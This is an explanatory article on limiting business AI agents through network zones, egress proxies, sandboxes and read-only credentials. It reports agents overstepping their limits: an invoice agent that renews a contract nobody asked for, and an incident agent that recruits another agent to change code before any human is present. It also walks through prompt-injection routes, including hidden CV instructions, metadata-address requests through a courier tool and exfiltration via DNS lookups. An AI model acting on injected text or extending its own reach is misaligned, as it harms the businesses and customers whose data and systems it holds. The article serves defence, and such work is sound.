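# Network Restrictions and Read-Only Access for AI Models in Business

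## Deployed models, agents and the damage they can do

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Businesses connect these models to their customer databases, mail, source code and payment systems through software that turns the model's output into actions, such as looking up a record, changing it or sending a message. A model connected in this way is an agent. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them through the material they read. Two security measures much older than language models limit the resulting harm. Network restrictions control which machines an agent can exchange data with, and read-only access lets it retrieve business data without changing it. Both work outside the model, so a database that grants an agent only read permission rejects a deletion whatever text the model has produced.

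### The parts of a deployment

The model often runs on the computers of the company that sells it, and it produces only text. Software called the harness passes instructions, data and results to the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. A harness can run on an employee's laptop, on a company server or at a provider. It provides no isolation by itself, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams.

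An agent acts through its tools, which are functions such as searching tickets or sending an email. Many businesses supply them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. For most tools, the harness also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. The tools connect the agent to data stores, such as the ticket archive, the customer database and the shared documents.

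Suppose an employee of an online shop types "summarise this customer's case and draft a reply". In a plausible setup, the request runs like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the employee's request. Data enters from all three.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. If an outside provider hosts the model, data leaves the company here, before any tool has run.
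3. The model's output asks for a ticket search. The harness attaches a credential, and the ticketing system returns the customer's emails. Data enters, and this time an outsider wrote it.
4. The model's output asks for the account record. Name, address, orders and payments enter the prompt, and leave for the provider with the next call to the model.
5. The agent looks up the parcel on the courier's website. The parcel number leaves in the web address, and a page that a third party controls enters.
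6. The model writes the summary and the draft, and the harness saves the draft in the case file. Business data changes for the first time.
7. The employee, or the harness on its own, sends the reply. Data leaves for good, since nobody can recall an email from a stranger's inbox.

The request concerned one customer, but the credential used for the account record may well give access to every customer's record. The ticketing connection may allow edits and deletions as well as searches. OpenAI notes that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action it exposes.

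### Error and manipulation

Some failures happen without an attacker. The shop's agent might open the record of another customer with the same surname and put that person's address in the reply. OpenAI describes a subtler case, in which every component permits the action. An agent that processes invoices finds that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The rules may allow both the vendor and the amount, but a renewal commits the firm to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

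Prompt injection needs an attacker, though not a very technical one. Someone hides instructions in content the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, in which users persuade a model to say something its maker doesn't want it to say. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor, while prompt injection harms the user or the user's employer, who may never see the hidden instructions.

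The weakness lies in how models process a prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, uses the example of a recruiter's model that scores CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden instructions to approve it for interview. Programmers can prevent the equivalent attack on a conventional database by passing it a value in a form that it will never run as a command. A language model has no separate channel for such values. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, which includes both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV.

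Developers now train models to resist injected instructions, with real results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduced a comparison from July in which attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The route of the attack also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for Sol, in which about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat worked, against 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes. At the higher rate, a shop that receives fifty attacks a year hidden in customers' emails should expect about two to work.

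Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to attack Claude Code, its programming agent. In August 2026, Willison reported in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that none of the 720 attempts had succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a targeted attack, built by a security researcher later that month, worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. The two results are compatible because the 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and a real attacker can try others. In June, Willison (2026) had discussed another assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, and still advised against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage. That advice seems right, since these tests indicate how often an attack might get through but don't measure how much damage it could then do.

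### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

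The user had no authority over that file, but the compiler did. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each job. He proposed requiring a program to present a specific permission with each action. The compiler would then have tried to write the debugging output under the user's authority, and the operating system would have refused.

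The shop's agent is in much the same position. It works for the employee and holds the shop's credentials while it reads a customer's words. If the customer's email contains an instruction and the model follows it, the ticketing system accepts the request because the credential is valid. David C doubts that the classical remedy works here, since nothing inside the model keeps the sources of its instructions apart, and calls language models "inherently confusable". David C therefore advises sizing the risk as though the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and also passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is attractive, but applied strictly it would bar the shop's agent from the internal account notes as soon as it had opened the customer's email, and those notes are half of what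 the employee wanted in the summary.

The shop can add "never reveal another customer's data" to the model's standing instructions, and probably should, but the model receives that sentence as more text alongside the email. The instruction makes a disclosure less likely, though the agent is still able to make one. OpenAI says, "Instructions alone are a weak defense." Rules that developers train into the model have the same defect, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains. A trained rule holds with some probability, which shifts with the input and the context, and an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails. The paper compares such rules with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops the processor from running anything in a marked region of memory. Programmers can build on that setting because it works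 every time, whereas attackers could exploit the failures of a version that worked 99% of the time.

### Least privilege

The standard way to handle programs that nobody can fully trust is to limit their access. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, collected eight design principles for secure systems, including least privilege. The original page is still used in teaching, for example by Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, for computer-security students in San Diego. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose, according to the paper, is to limit the damage from "an accident or error", with misuse a secondary concern. The principle therefore covers mistakes, such as a wrong surname, as well as attacks, such as a hostile email. Another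 of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should start from no access and list what it permits, because a forgotten entry then causes a refusal that somebody will notice.

Least privilege requires someone to know in advance which permissions a task needs. The developer of an ordinary phone app builds it for a fixed set of tasks and declares the permissions they need, and others can check the code against that declaration. An agent has no fixed code to check, and the user gives it a task in a written request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment "we're done" on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody could have listed those permissions before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same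 issue, the agent should lose write access. However, its context already holds text from the issue page, which an outsider may have written, so software that works out the new permissions from that context could be misled. Clearing the context first is safe but discards the work so far.

A business that sets permissions in advance will tend to set them for the broadest task it expects, so most requests will run with more access than they need. An agent's abilities can also change while its permissions stay the same. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes an agent that Anthropic uses during security incidents. It could read production logs, post in the company's Slack chat and draft a report. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault and, before any human was present, messaged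 a second agent that could write code to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm resulted, but permission to post in a chat channel had given the agent a route to the source code. Clinton concludes that companies should limit access and actions without relying on what they believe the current model cannot do.

### Measuring the possible damage

OpenAI's August 2026 guide offers three terms for sizing a deployment and illustrates them with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. The table applies them to the shop, assuming the credential gives access to all customer records, the agent can fetch any web page, and an employee must approve each reply.

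| Term | Meaning | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Everything open to the agent before any control is counted: what it can read, what it can do and where it can send things | All customer records, the case files, the whole web, outgoing mail |
| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after the enforced controls | Disclosure of any record through a web request; a harmful reply that the employee approves by mistake |
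| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome before another independent decision is required | Customer records sent to an attacker's website, one request after another |

The approval step does nothing about the worst entry in the table, although it looks like the main safeguard. OpenAI notes that approving the sending neither undoes the sensitive read nor closes other permitted paths. It would help more to limit the credential to the current case and the agent's network access to the courier's site. The maximum completed effect would then shrink to roughly one customer's details in a request to the courier, or a bad draft in one file.

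The possible damage would still be greater than that, because it includes any action the employee approves without reading the request. Approval is an independent decision only if the employee reads what they are approving. In a controlled study that Anthropic published and Willison relayed, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts, and 13.6% of them refused it.

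### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison proposed a quicker check specifically for data theft. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, a combination he called the lethal trifecta. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this attack.

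The shop's agent has all three, and it got them from a routine request. Removing the web lookup would not be enough either, because the customer who wrote the untrusted email also receives the reply, which could itself leak private data. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, regards this as normal for useful agents, because people want them to read private data, understand outside material and act, and pilot projects fail when the limits are too tight.

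Willison's trifecta leaves out destruction. An agent that cannot send anything can still delete the order history. The Agents Rule of Two, a related guideline that McKerchar cites, covers this by replacing outward communication with the power to change things in the outside world. It allows an agent at most two of the three properties. Neither test does much to address plain error. Clinton puts the agent-specific risk "near zero" when an agent reads no untrusted content. Anthropic's incident agent met that condition, and it still recruited a colleague to change the code.

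If one part of the trifecta has to be removed, Willison would usually choose outward communication, because the agent loses the least without it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that became available for personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound requests. With it on, injected text can still distort the answer the user reads.

Network restrictions limit where data can go and which systems an agent's actions can reach. In the shop, they govern the call to the model provider, the courier lookup and the outgoing mail. The access mode governs what the agent can alter, from the saved draft to the customer record. Sending the reply falls under both, since write access covers effects such as sending and paying as well as changes to stored data. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already had an entry for each idea. It defined "confinement" as letting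 a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it could not release the information, and its example of a "permission" was the right to read, as contrasted with the right to write. Neither control replaces the other, because a read-only agent on an open network can still give away the whole customer database, and a confined agent with write access can still erase it.

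## Where the model sits on the network and who can reach it

The online shop's first network decision is where its model runs. The harness can call a provider over the internet, a cloud company through a private endpoint, or a server that the shop runs itself. Each choice puts a different boundary around the model and leaves a different party in control of it. The agent's ability to affect the shop's data depends mostly on how the shop divides its own network.

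### Three places to run a model

With a provider's public interface, the harness sends each prompt over the internet to an address that anyone can contact, and the provider checks a key before running the model. Encryption hides the prompt from the networks in between, but the provider has to decrypt it. The provider controls the machines that run the model, and the business controls the harness and the tools. If the provider also runs the harness, OpenAI makes the provider responsible for securing the service and keeping customers separate from one another, while the business still decides who may start an agent and which data it may use.

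A private endpoint gives the model service an address inside the customer's virtual network, which is a private section of a cloud company's data centres. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers one for Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers. Machines on the customer's network can call a model without a public address or any connection to the internet. This is the main benefit for confining an agent, because the harness can keep using its model on a network that has no other outside connection.

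Even over a private connection, the prompt goes to whoever runs the model. OpenAI offers such a connection to its own models for customers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the documentation says that it "changes only the network path". The harness looks up a host name in the company's private directory and gets an internal address. The request then travels over Azure's private network to a gateway at OpenAI, which passes it to the machines running the model. Each request still needs a valid key. Customers who use the connection can't use OpenAI's option to accept their requests only from listed addresses, so a thief could presumably use a stolen key over the internet.

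Adding a private endpoint does not necessarily turn off public access. In Foundry, Azure's service for building agents, public access has a separate setting, which an administrator has to set to "Disabled". If someone later turns public access back on, the private endpoint keeps working and users inside the network see no difference. The host name resolves to the private address on the customer's network and to the public address everywhere else, so a useful test has to include a connection attempt from outside.

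Private endpoints cover only part of an agent's traffic. According to Microsoft's list of tools for isolated deployments, calls to private MCP servers go through the customer's network, but the web search, Bing and SharePoint tools use public endpoints. Unless an administrator blocks those tools, an agent in an "isolated" deployment can still read pages that strangers wrote and send search terms outside the network.

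Google's platform has a similar gap. Google Cloud offers private endpoints for calling models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, and a separate interface that lets Google's managed services reach into the customer's network. By default, most managed services that use this interface keep their own internet access, according to Google Cloud. To block it, the customer has to place the project inside a service perimeter, a boundary that Google enforces around the customer's cloud resources. The service that runs agents is an exception and has no internet access until the customer supplies a proxy. The interface can also give Google's services a route to other networks connected to the customer's, including those in offices and other clouds, so Google recommends firewall rules at the point where the interface enters the customer's network.

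A private endpoint hides the traffic and the entry point from the public internet, but it does not limit what an authorised agent does. AWS's default policy for a Bedrock endpoint allows full access to the service. To restrict access, the customer has to attach a narrower policy that names the permitted users, operations and models. AWS sets the same default for its Agent Registry, where a customer can also put a firewall rule on the endpoint. AWS's sample policy for Bedrock permits only running a model, which is sensible, but it checks only the type of request, not the text inside. A hostile email from a shopper reaches the shop's model as easily over a private connection as over a public one, and the model's tools then act with whatever credentials they hold.

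The third placement uses an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. The shop runs the model on its own server, so prompts stay on its network. The shop also takes over the provider's work, including logins and updates. Many people run these models with a free program called Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* notes that changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. An administrator would have to change that setting to let a harness on another machine call the model.

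A self-hosted model can also run with no internet connection. Staff then bring in the parameters and updates on physical media or through a controlled transfer point, and no data goes out to a provider or directly to an attacker. This arrangement would suit the shop's agent poorly. The agent would lose the courier lookup, and it would need a gateway to send replies, so the system would no longer be offline. Customers' emails would also have to get in, and instructions hidden in them could still make the agent damage the order history. An offline model suits work whose inputs and outputs stay inside the company, such as searching an archive of old contracts.

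### Zones inside the company

Wherever the model runs, the shop can place the parts of the deployment in separate zones and use firewalls to block every connection the agent doesn't need. The table gives a plausible set of rules. If the shop uses a private endpoint, the endpoint takes the place of the model server.

| Zone | May open connections to | May not open connections to |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | The harness | Model server, tool servers, data stores |
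| Harness | Model server, tool servers | Data stores |
| Model server | Nothing | Everything |
| Tool servers | Each to its own data store; the courier tool also to the outbound proxy | Other tool servers, other data stores |
| Data stores | Nothing | Everything |
| Administration | Every zone | The open internet |

No other zone may connect to the administration zone, and no machine that runs an agent or its tools may connect to the cloud metadata address. The rules govern which side may start a connection. Replies return over the same connection, so a data store can answer a query even though it cannot start a connection itself.

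The user interface is the page where employees type their requests, and it can connect only to the harness. The harness adds the standing instructions, checks who is asking and records what happens. An intruder on an employee's laptop could bypass those steps if the laptop could connect directly to the model server, and could issue refunds without using a model if it could connect to the tool servers. The shop can also keep the page off the internet. Google Cloud's *Configure private UI access* describes giving the page an internal address that staff reach through the company's private connections.

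The harness has no route to the data stores because a database accepts any query the credential permits, while a tool server offers a few functions, such as searching tickets. Some harnesses also run code the model writes, which could bypass the tools and query the database if it had a direct route and a credential.

A model server receives prompts and returns text, so it doesn't need to open outbound connections. Blocking them also protects the model. Ollama includes commands for downloading and uploading models, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) lists them as a way for an intruder to steal a company's fine-tuned model. The upload would fail on a server that can't open outbound connections.

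Each tool server reaches one data store, so a fault in the ticket tool does not expose the payment records. Data stores do not start connections, because an intruder who controlled one could use it to send its contents out of the network. Instead, the administration zone fetches the backups. Staff also change firewall rules and credentials from that zone, so an agent with a route into it might be able to remove all the other limits.

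### The metadata address

Cloud machines can usually get information about themselves from the address 169.254.169.254. This information often includes temporary credentials for the cloud services the machine may use, which programs need in order to work without stored passwords. An outsider cannot reach the address directly because it works only from the machine itself, but a tool running there that fetches any web page the model names can reach it for them.

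The shop's courier lookup can be made to request internal addresses unless someone has restricted it. For example, a customer's email might tell the agent to check the parcel at 169.254.169.254. The tool server would make the request from inside the network, the metadata service at that address would return the machine's credentials, and they would enter the prompt as if they were tracking information. A second injected instruction could then make the agent send them out. Security texts call the first step, in which the attacker gets the server to make the request, server-side request forgery.

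Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested whether MCP servers open to the internet could be made to request a cloud metadata address. Padilla gave that address to each tool that accepts a web address, then looked for cloud metadata in the answer or an unusual delay. The test flagged 29 of 414 servers (7%). In one case that Padilla counted as confirmed, the answer took 11.9 seconds instead of the normal 0.3. Such a delay suggests that the server tried the request, but doesn't show that it returned any credentials.

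A firewall between zones cannot stop this request because the request never leaves its zone. The block has to be on the machine, for instance in the sandbox where the tool runs. Amazon's newer version of the metadata service also requires a token that a simple page fetch cannot obtain. If both measures fail, the damage depends on what the machine's credentials permit, which is a good reason to give a machine that runs courier lookups almost no permissions.

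### From one agent to its neighbours

Intruders who take control of one machine usually try to reach others. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five other national cyber agencies co-wrote in May 2026, describes a hypothetical company whose agent sorts support tickets. The company adds a third-party scheduling component and gives it broad access. An attacker takes over the component, uses the agent's account functions, and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing on the network separates them.

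In the shop, the same attack might start in the courier tool. On an undivided network, the attacker's program could try every internal address until it found the refund agent's tool server. That server may well have no login, because its developers assumed that only the refund agent would call it. If so, the attacker could order refunds directly. With the rules in the table, the firewall drops any attempt to contact another tool server, so the attacker can use only the courier tool's own data and its route to the proxy.

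For this reason, the agencies recommend segmentation, with high-risk agents in their own domains. The shop would give the refund agent its own harness, tool servers and credentials. Two agents that share a harness are in the same zone, even if the network diagram separates them, because an intruder who controls the harness controls both.

The guidance also recommends that agents have "no write access to logs". In another of its scenarios, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it write access to the whole file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The table's rules fit this advice if the administration zone collects the logs from the other zones. An intruder in the harness could still falsify entries before collection, but could not erase the copies already collected.

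Separate zones do not stop an attack that travels through permitted data. If the support agent saves a note in the case file and the refund agent later reads it, the note can carry an injected instruction between them without breaking any rule in the table. Anthropic's incident agent recruited a second agent in much the same way, over a permitted chat channel. The agencies advise strict controls on such hand-offs. In the shop, the refund agent's tools could take only the order number from the case file and look up everything else in the order database, so that no free text from the support agent reaches the refund agent.

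### Servers left open to the internet

Many operators never set up even the outer boundary. In 2025 Goldberg, of the security company Knostic, found 1,862 MCP servers open to the internet, and all 119 the team checked by hand listed their tools to anyone who asked. Larger counts followed in 2026. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, sent MCP's opening message to 28,715 candidate addresses and recorded which live servers required a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* and GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* counted servers that listed their tools without requiring a login.

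The counts of open model servers mostly cover Ollama. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr sent "Hello" to the servers found and noted which ones answered. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a search Cisco had run in September 2025.

| Who scanned | When | Servers found | Without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 MCP | 3,233 (41%) |
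| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 MCP | All, at least for listing tools |
| GuidePoint Security | June 2026 | 2,305 MCP | All, at least for listing tools |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 MCP | 106 (23%) |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published early 2026 | 175,108 Ollama | Not measured |
| Marr | Early 2026 | Over 5,200 Ollama | 1,652 (about 31%) |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | About 12,000 Ollama | All |
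| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 Ollama | Not measured |

The best estimate of the share of MCP servers without a login is probably the 41% from Zhou and colleagues, because their scan was large and included servers that rejected users without a login. Padilla's headline figure is much higher, but it measures the 91.8% of audited servers that lacked OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to a user's account in another. A server without OAuth may still require a key, and the audit left out servers that rejected the opening message for lack of a login.

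The totals are less certain than the shares. Censys had over 21,000 MCP servers in its data by 6 May, but it had begun scanning only on 24 April, so much of the rise may be servers that were already online. SentinelLABS counted every Ollama server it saw over 293 days, 36% of which appeared only once. Its persistent core of about 23,000 is close to insecurestack's figure. The search that insecurestack repeated had returned only 1,139 servers in September 2025, but better indexing explains part of the increase since then. Some of the servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a count from 2025, tried to exclude decoys by leaving out machines running more than 45 services, and found about 10,600 servers.

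An open model server mostly gives strangers free computing at the owner's expense. SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of the Ollama servers advertised tool calling, but in Ollama that label describes what the model can output, and there may be no tool connected to it. An open MCP server is usually worse because its purpose is to provide tools. Censys counted 1,056 that offered direct database queries and 687 that offered control of the machine, including about 90 with tools whose names meant "run command". Censys didn't try any of the tools, so some may not work. GuidePoint found 28 healthcare servers, some of which offered queries on patient databases, but an AI model had categorized the results and the researchers only spot-checked them.

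Attackers are looking for these servers too. One small web server that ran no AI software logged systematic searches for MCP servers and model endpoints over 14 days, according to an analysis published by SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). GuidePoint's team built its own search in under a day, using an AI to write the scanning program.

Adding a login would help, but logins have faults too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. They also checked a random sample of the servers with no login. Most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one gave access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records, with names, phone numbers and home addresses. The company had intended the server for internal use and had forgotten to require a login. If the server had been in a zone with no route from the internet, the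 same mistake would have exposed the records only to the machines allowed to contact it.

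## Limiting the outside addresses an agent can contact

The shop's courier tool can reach the internet only through an outbound proxy. A proxy makes connections on behalf of other programs, and it can refuse any destination not on its allowlist. An agent restricted this way can still read customers' emails and account records, but it has few places to send them.

### One request through a proxy

Suppose the agent looks up a parcel at track.courier.example, an invented address. If the shop copied the design of the sandbox in Claude Code, which Anthropic documents in detail, the request would run like this:

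1. The courier tool's code asks for the page. Settings on the machine tell web programs to use the proxy, so the code contacts the proxy and gives it the host name.
2. The code has no other route out. On Linux, it runs in a network namespace, a separate set of network connections with no link to the real network. A program that ignores the proxy settings gets an error.
3. The proxy compares the host name with the allowlist.
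4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the cloud metadata address, and otherwise connects. Addresses on the company's internal network pass this check, so the shop still needs its firewalls between zones.
5. If the name is not on the list, the proxy refuses the connection or holds it until someone decides.
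6. The proxy records the host, the time and the decision.

Claude Code can handle an unlisted host in several ways. The user can allow it for the current session or permanently. In an automatic mode, a second model reviews the hosts a command needs, and its approval lasts only while that command runs. A strict setting blocks the host without asking the user. The shop should probably use the strict setting, because a support employee has little basis for judging whether an unfamiliar host belongs to the courier.

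A company can limit which outside addresses an agent contacts by using common software. A July 2026 post from CNCF, the foundation that looks after the Kubernetes software, describes a small test with an agent called OpenClaw. Firewall rules dropped all outbound traffic except what went through NGINX, a widely used web server that can also act as a proxy. NGINX allowed two domains and logged each request, and those logs became the basis for more detailed rules.

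### Why the proxy runs outside the sandbox

An agent may have written the code in its sandbox by following an injected instruction. If the proxy ran beside that code with the same permissions, the code could edit the allowlist, stop the proxy or read any passwords the proxy held. When the proxy runs outside the sandbox, the code can only send it requests. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes a strict version, in which the agent's container starts with no network. The only way out is a socket, a local channel between programs, that connects to a proxy on the host machine.

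The allowlist needs the same protection as the proxy. In a tutorial from NVIDIA, an agent in a sandbox tries to change a file on GitHub, and the proxy blocks the request whatever token the agent uses. The user has to update the policy from their own machine, which they do by copying the reason for the refusal from the agent's answer into a second agent outside the sandbox. This is convenient, but it passes text from a confined agent to one that can change the rules, so the user should check what the new rule permits.

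### What each filter can read

A proxy like Claude Code's relies on programs to send it their requests. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes a setup that doesn't rely on this, because the network routes all traffic through a firewall. In its example, an agent operates a web browser on a private section of the network. The browser's request goes first to a gateway that replaces its private address with a public one, and then to the firewall. The firewall reads the destination's name and either forwards or drops the request. Replies must return through the same firewall, which requires a separate routing rule.

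The firewall can read the server's name because most encrypted connections begin with an unencrypted message that includes it. The client sends this message only after the connection has opened, so a stricter setting that blocked the opening packets would prevent the firewall from receiving the name. AWS therefore tells customers to let connections open and then drop the unlisted ones. This briefly leaves the client connected to a forbidden server. AWS offers a feature called session holding, which keeps the traffic from reaching the server until the firewall has checked the name.

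The server name is one of four things a filter can examine.

| Filter on | What it reads | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | The numerical address and port of any connection | Which of several sites at a shared address the program wants | Updating the list whenever a service changes its addresses |
| Name lookup | The name a program looks up before connecting | Connections made directly to a numerical address | A list of names to maintain |
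| Server name | The name in the opening message | Whether the name is true, and everything after it | A firewall on the only route out |
| Decrypted content | The full web address, the type of request and the data sent | Data the program encrypted itself before sending | Certificates on every client, higher charges and a proxy that can read everything |

IP filters work for every kind of traffic, including database connections, but many websites share addresses and change them without notice. Anthropic's published example container for Claude Code looks up the addresses of its permitted hosts when it starts and allows those addresses, according to Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*. If a host moves to a new address during a long session, the container presumably loses contact with it.

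Name lookups need a filter because a lookup can carry data. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could look up "smith-14-mill-lane.attacker.example". The lookup service would forward the query to the attacker's name server, revealing the customer's address even if the agent never connected to a website. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* explains that lookups through the standard service on Amazon's cloud do not pass through the network firewall, and it puts a lookup filter in the first phase of its plan, before the firewall. Claude Code's proxy avoids the problem by checking the allowlist before it looks up a name, and the sandboxed code can't send lookups of its own.

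A server-name filter relies on the name the client gives. Code could name track.courier.example in the opening message while connecting to an attacker's numerical address, and the filter would let it through. AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* describes an added check that the address came from a lookup of the permitted name. A proxy that does its own lookup doesn't need this check, because the client never chooses the address.

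Both designs are still vulnerable to domain fronting, in which the client names one site on a shared hosting network and then asks for a different one inside the encrypted connection. Only a filter that decrypts the traffic can detect this. Such a filter presents its own certificate to the client, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the real server. Every client has to trust that certificate, which the company must install and renew. Decryption also increases the fixed charge for AWS's firewall about 2.7-fold, according to *AWS Network FirewallでTLSインスペクションを有効化せずRoute 53 DNS Firewallと組み合わせてSNIスプーフィングを緩和しようとしてみた* (のんピ, 2026).

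In return, decryption allows much finer rules. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* can restrict an agent to particular paths on a site, but only with decryption switched on. NVIDIA's proxy lets the agent read files on GitHub and blocks requests to change them, so the network enforces a kind of read-only access. I expect few companies would find decryption worth the expense for a courier site that only tracks parcels. It makes more sense for a site such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account.

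### The Claude Code sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox limits network and file access, and the operating system enforces both limits on the shell commands the model writes. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords. It can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. The list of permitted domains starts empty.

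The network and file limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could read the keys a developer uses to log in to servers and send them to an attacker. If only the network were limited, the agent could add a line to the script that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, and that line would run outside the sandbox with full network access. The sandbox therefore blocks changes to such scripts and to Claude Code's own settings, even in folders where the agent can otherwise write.

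Because the operating system restricts what the commands can do, Claude Code can run most of them without asking permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced the sandbox, reports an 84% fall in permission prompts in the company's internal use. An engineer who used to answer 50 prompts a day would answer 8, and might read those 8 more carefully. The post doesn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers. Because the figure counts interruptions, it is good evidence that the sandbox saves time, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

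The launch post claimed that the sandbox leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". The current documentation calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary", which is more accurate given its defaults:

| Default | Effect | Stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox is off | Commands run with the user's full access | Set `enabled` to true |
| Claude Code continues if the sandbox can't start | A missing component removes the protection | Set `failIfUnavailable` to true |
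| The model may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox | A user, a second model or an existing rule can approve the retry | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false |
| An unlisted host usually leads to a prompt or a review | The list grows when users choose to save a host | Set `strictAllowlist` to true |
| File tools, web tools and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox | The sandbox's file and domain limits do not apply to them | Put the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime |

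An administrator can set these values centrally so that developers can't loosen them. Central settings matter most in the mode that skips permission prompts, because Claude Code then allows unlisted hosts unless the strict setting or an administrator's lock is on.

The last row of the table would matter most to the shop. Its agent works through MCP tools and may never run a shell command, so the built-in sandbox would not restrict the courier lookup. Anthropic recommends its sandbox runtime for such cases, since it can apply the same limits to a single MCP server. The runtime would be less suitable for the ticket tool, because most database drivers ignore proxy settings and can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to a permitted host. A firewall rule that opens one route from the ticket tool to its database is simpler.

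### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A proxy outside the sandbox can also hold the agent's credentials. The agent sends a request with a placeholder instead of the key, and the proxy inserts the real key before forwarding the request. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes this arrangement for Docker sandboxes, where the agent may find only the text "proxy-managed" in place of its key. An attacker who takes over the sandbox can copy the placeholder but can't use it anywhere else.

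Claude Code on the web applies the same idea to git, the program with which developers record changes to their code and upload them to sites such as GitHub. Each session runs on a virtual machine in Anthropic's cloud, and an upload, called a push, takes four steps:

1. The git program sends the push to Anthropic's proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and examines what the push would do.
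3. If the push is acceptable, the proxy replaces the limited credential with the user's real GitHub token.
4. The proxy forwards the push to GitHub.

Anthropic's descriptions of the second step differ. According to the launch post, the proxy ensures that the agent pushes only to the configured branch (a branch is a separate line of work within a project). Anthropic's current documentation describes a weaker check, in which the proxy rejects attempts to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch, but "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". For that, Anthropic refers customers to GitHub's branch protection rules. If a business relied on the launch post and never set up those rules, an injected agent might be able to change the branch from which the business releases its software.

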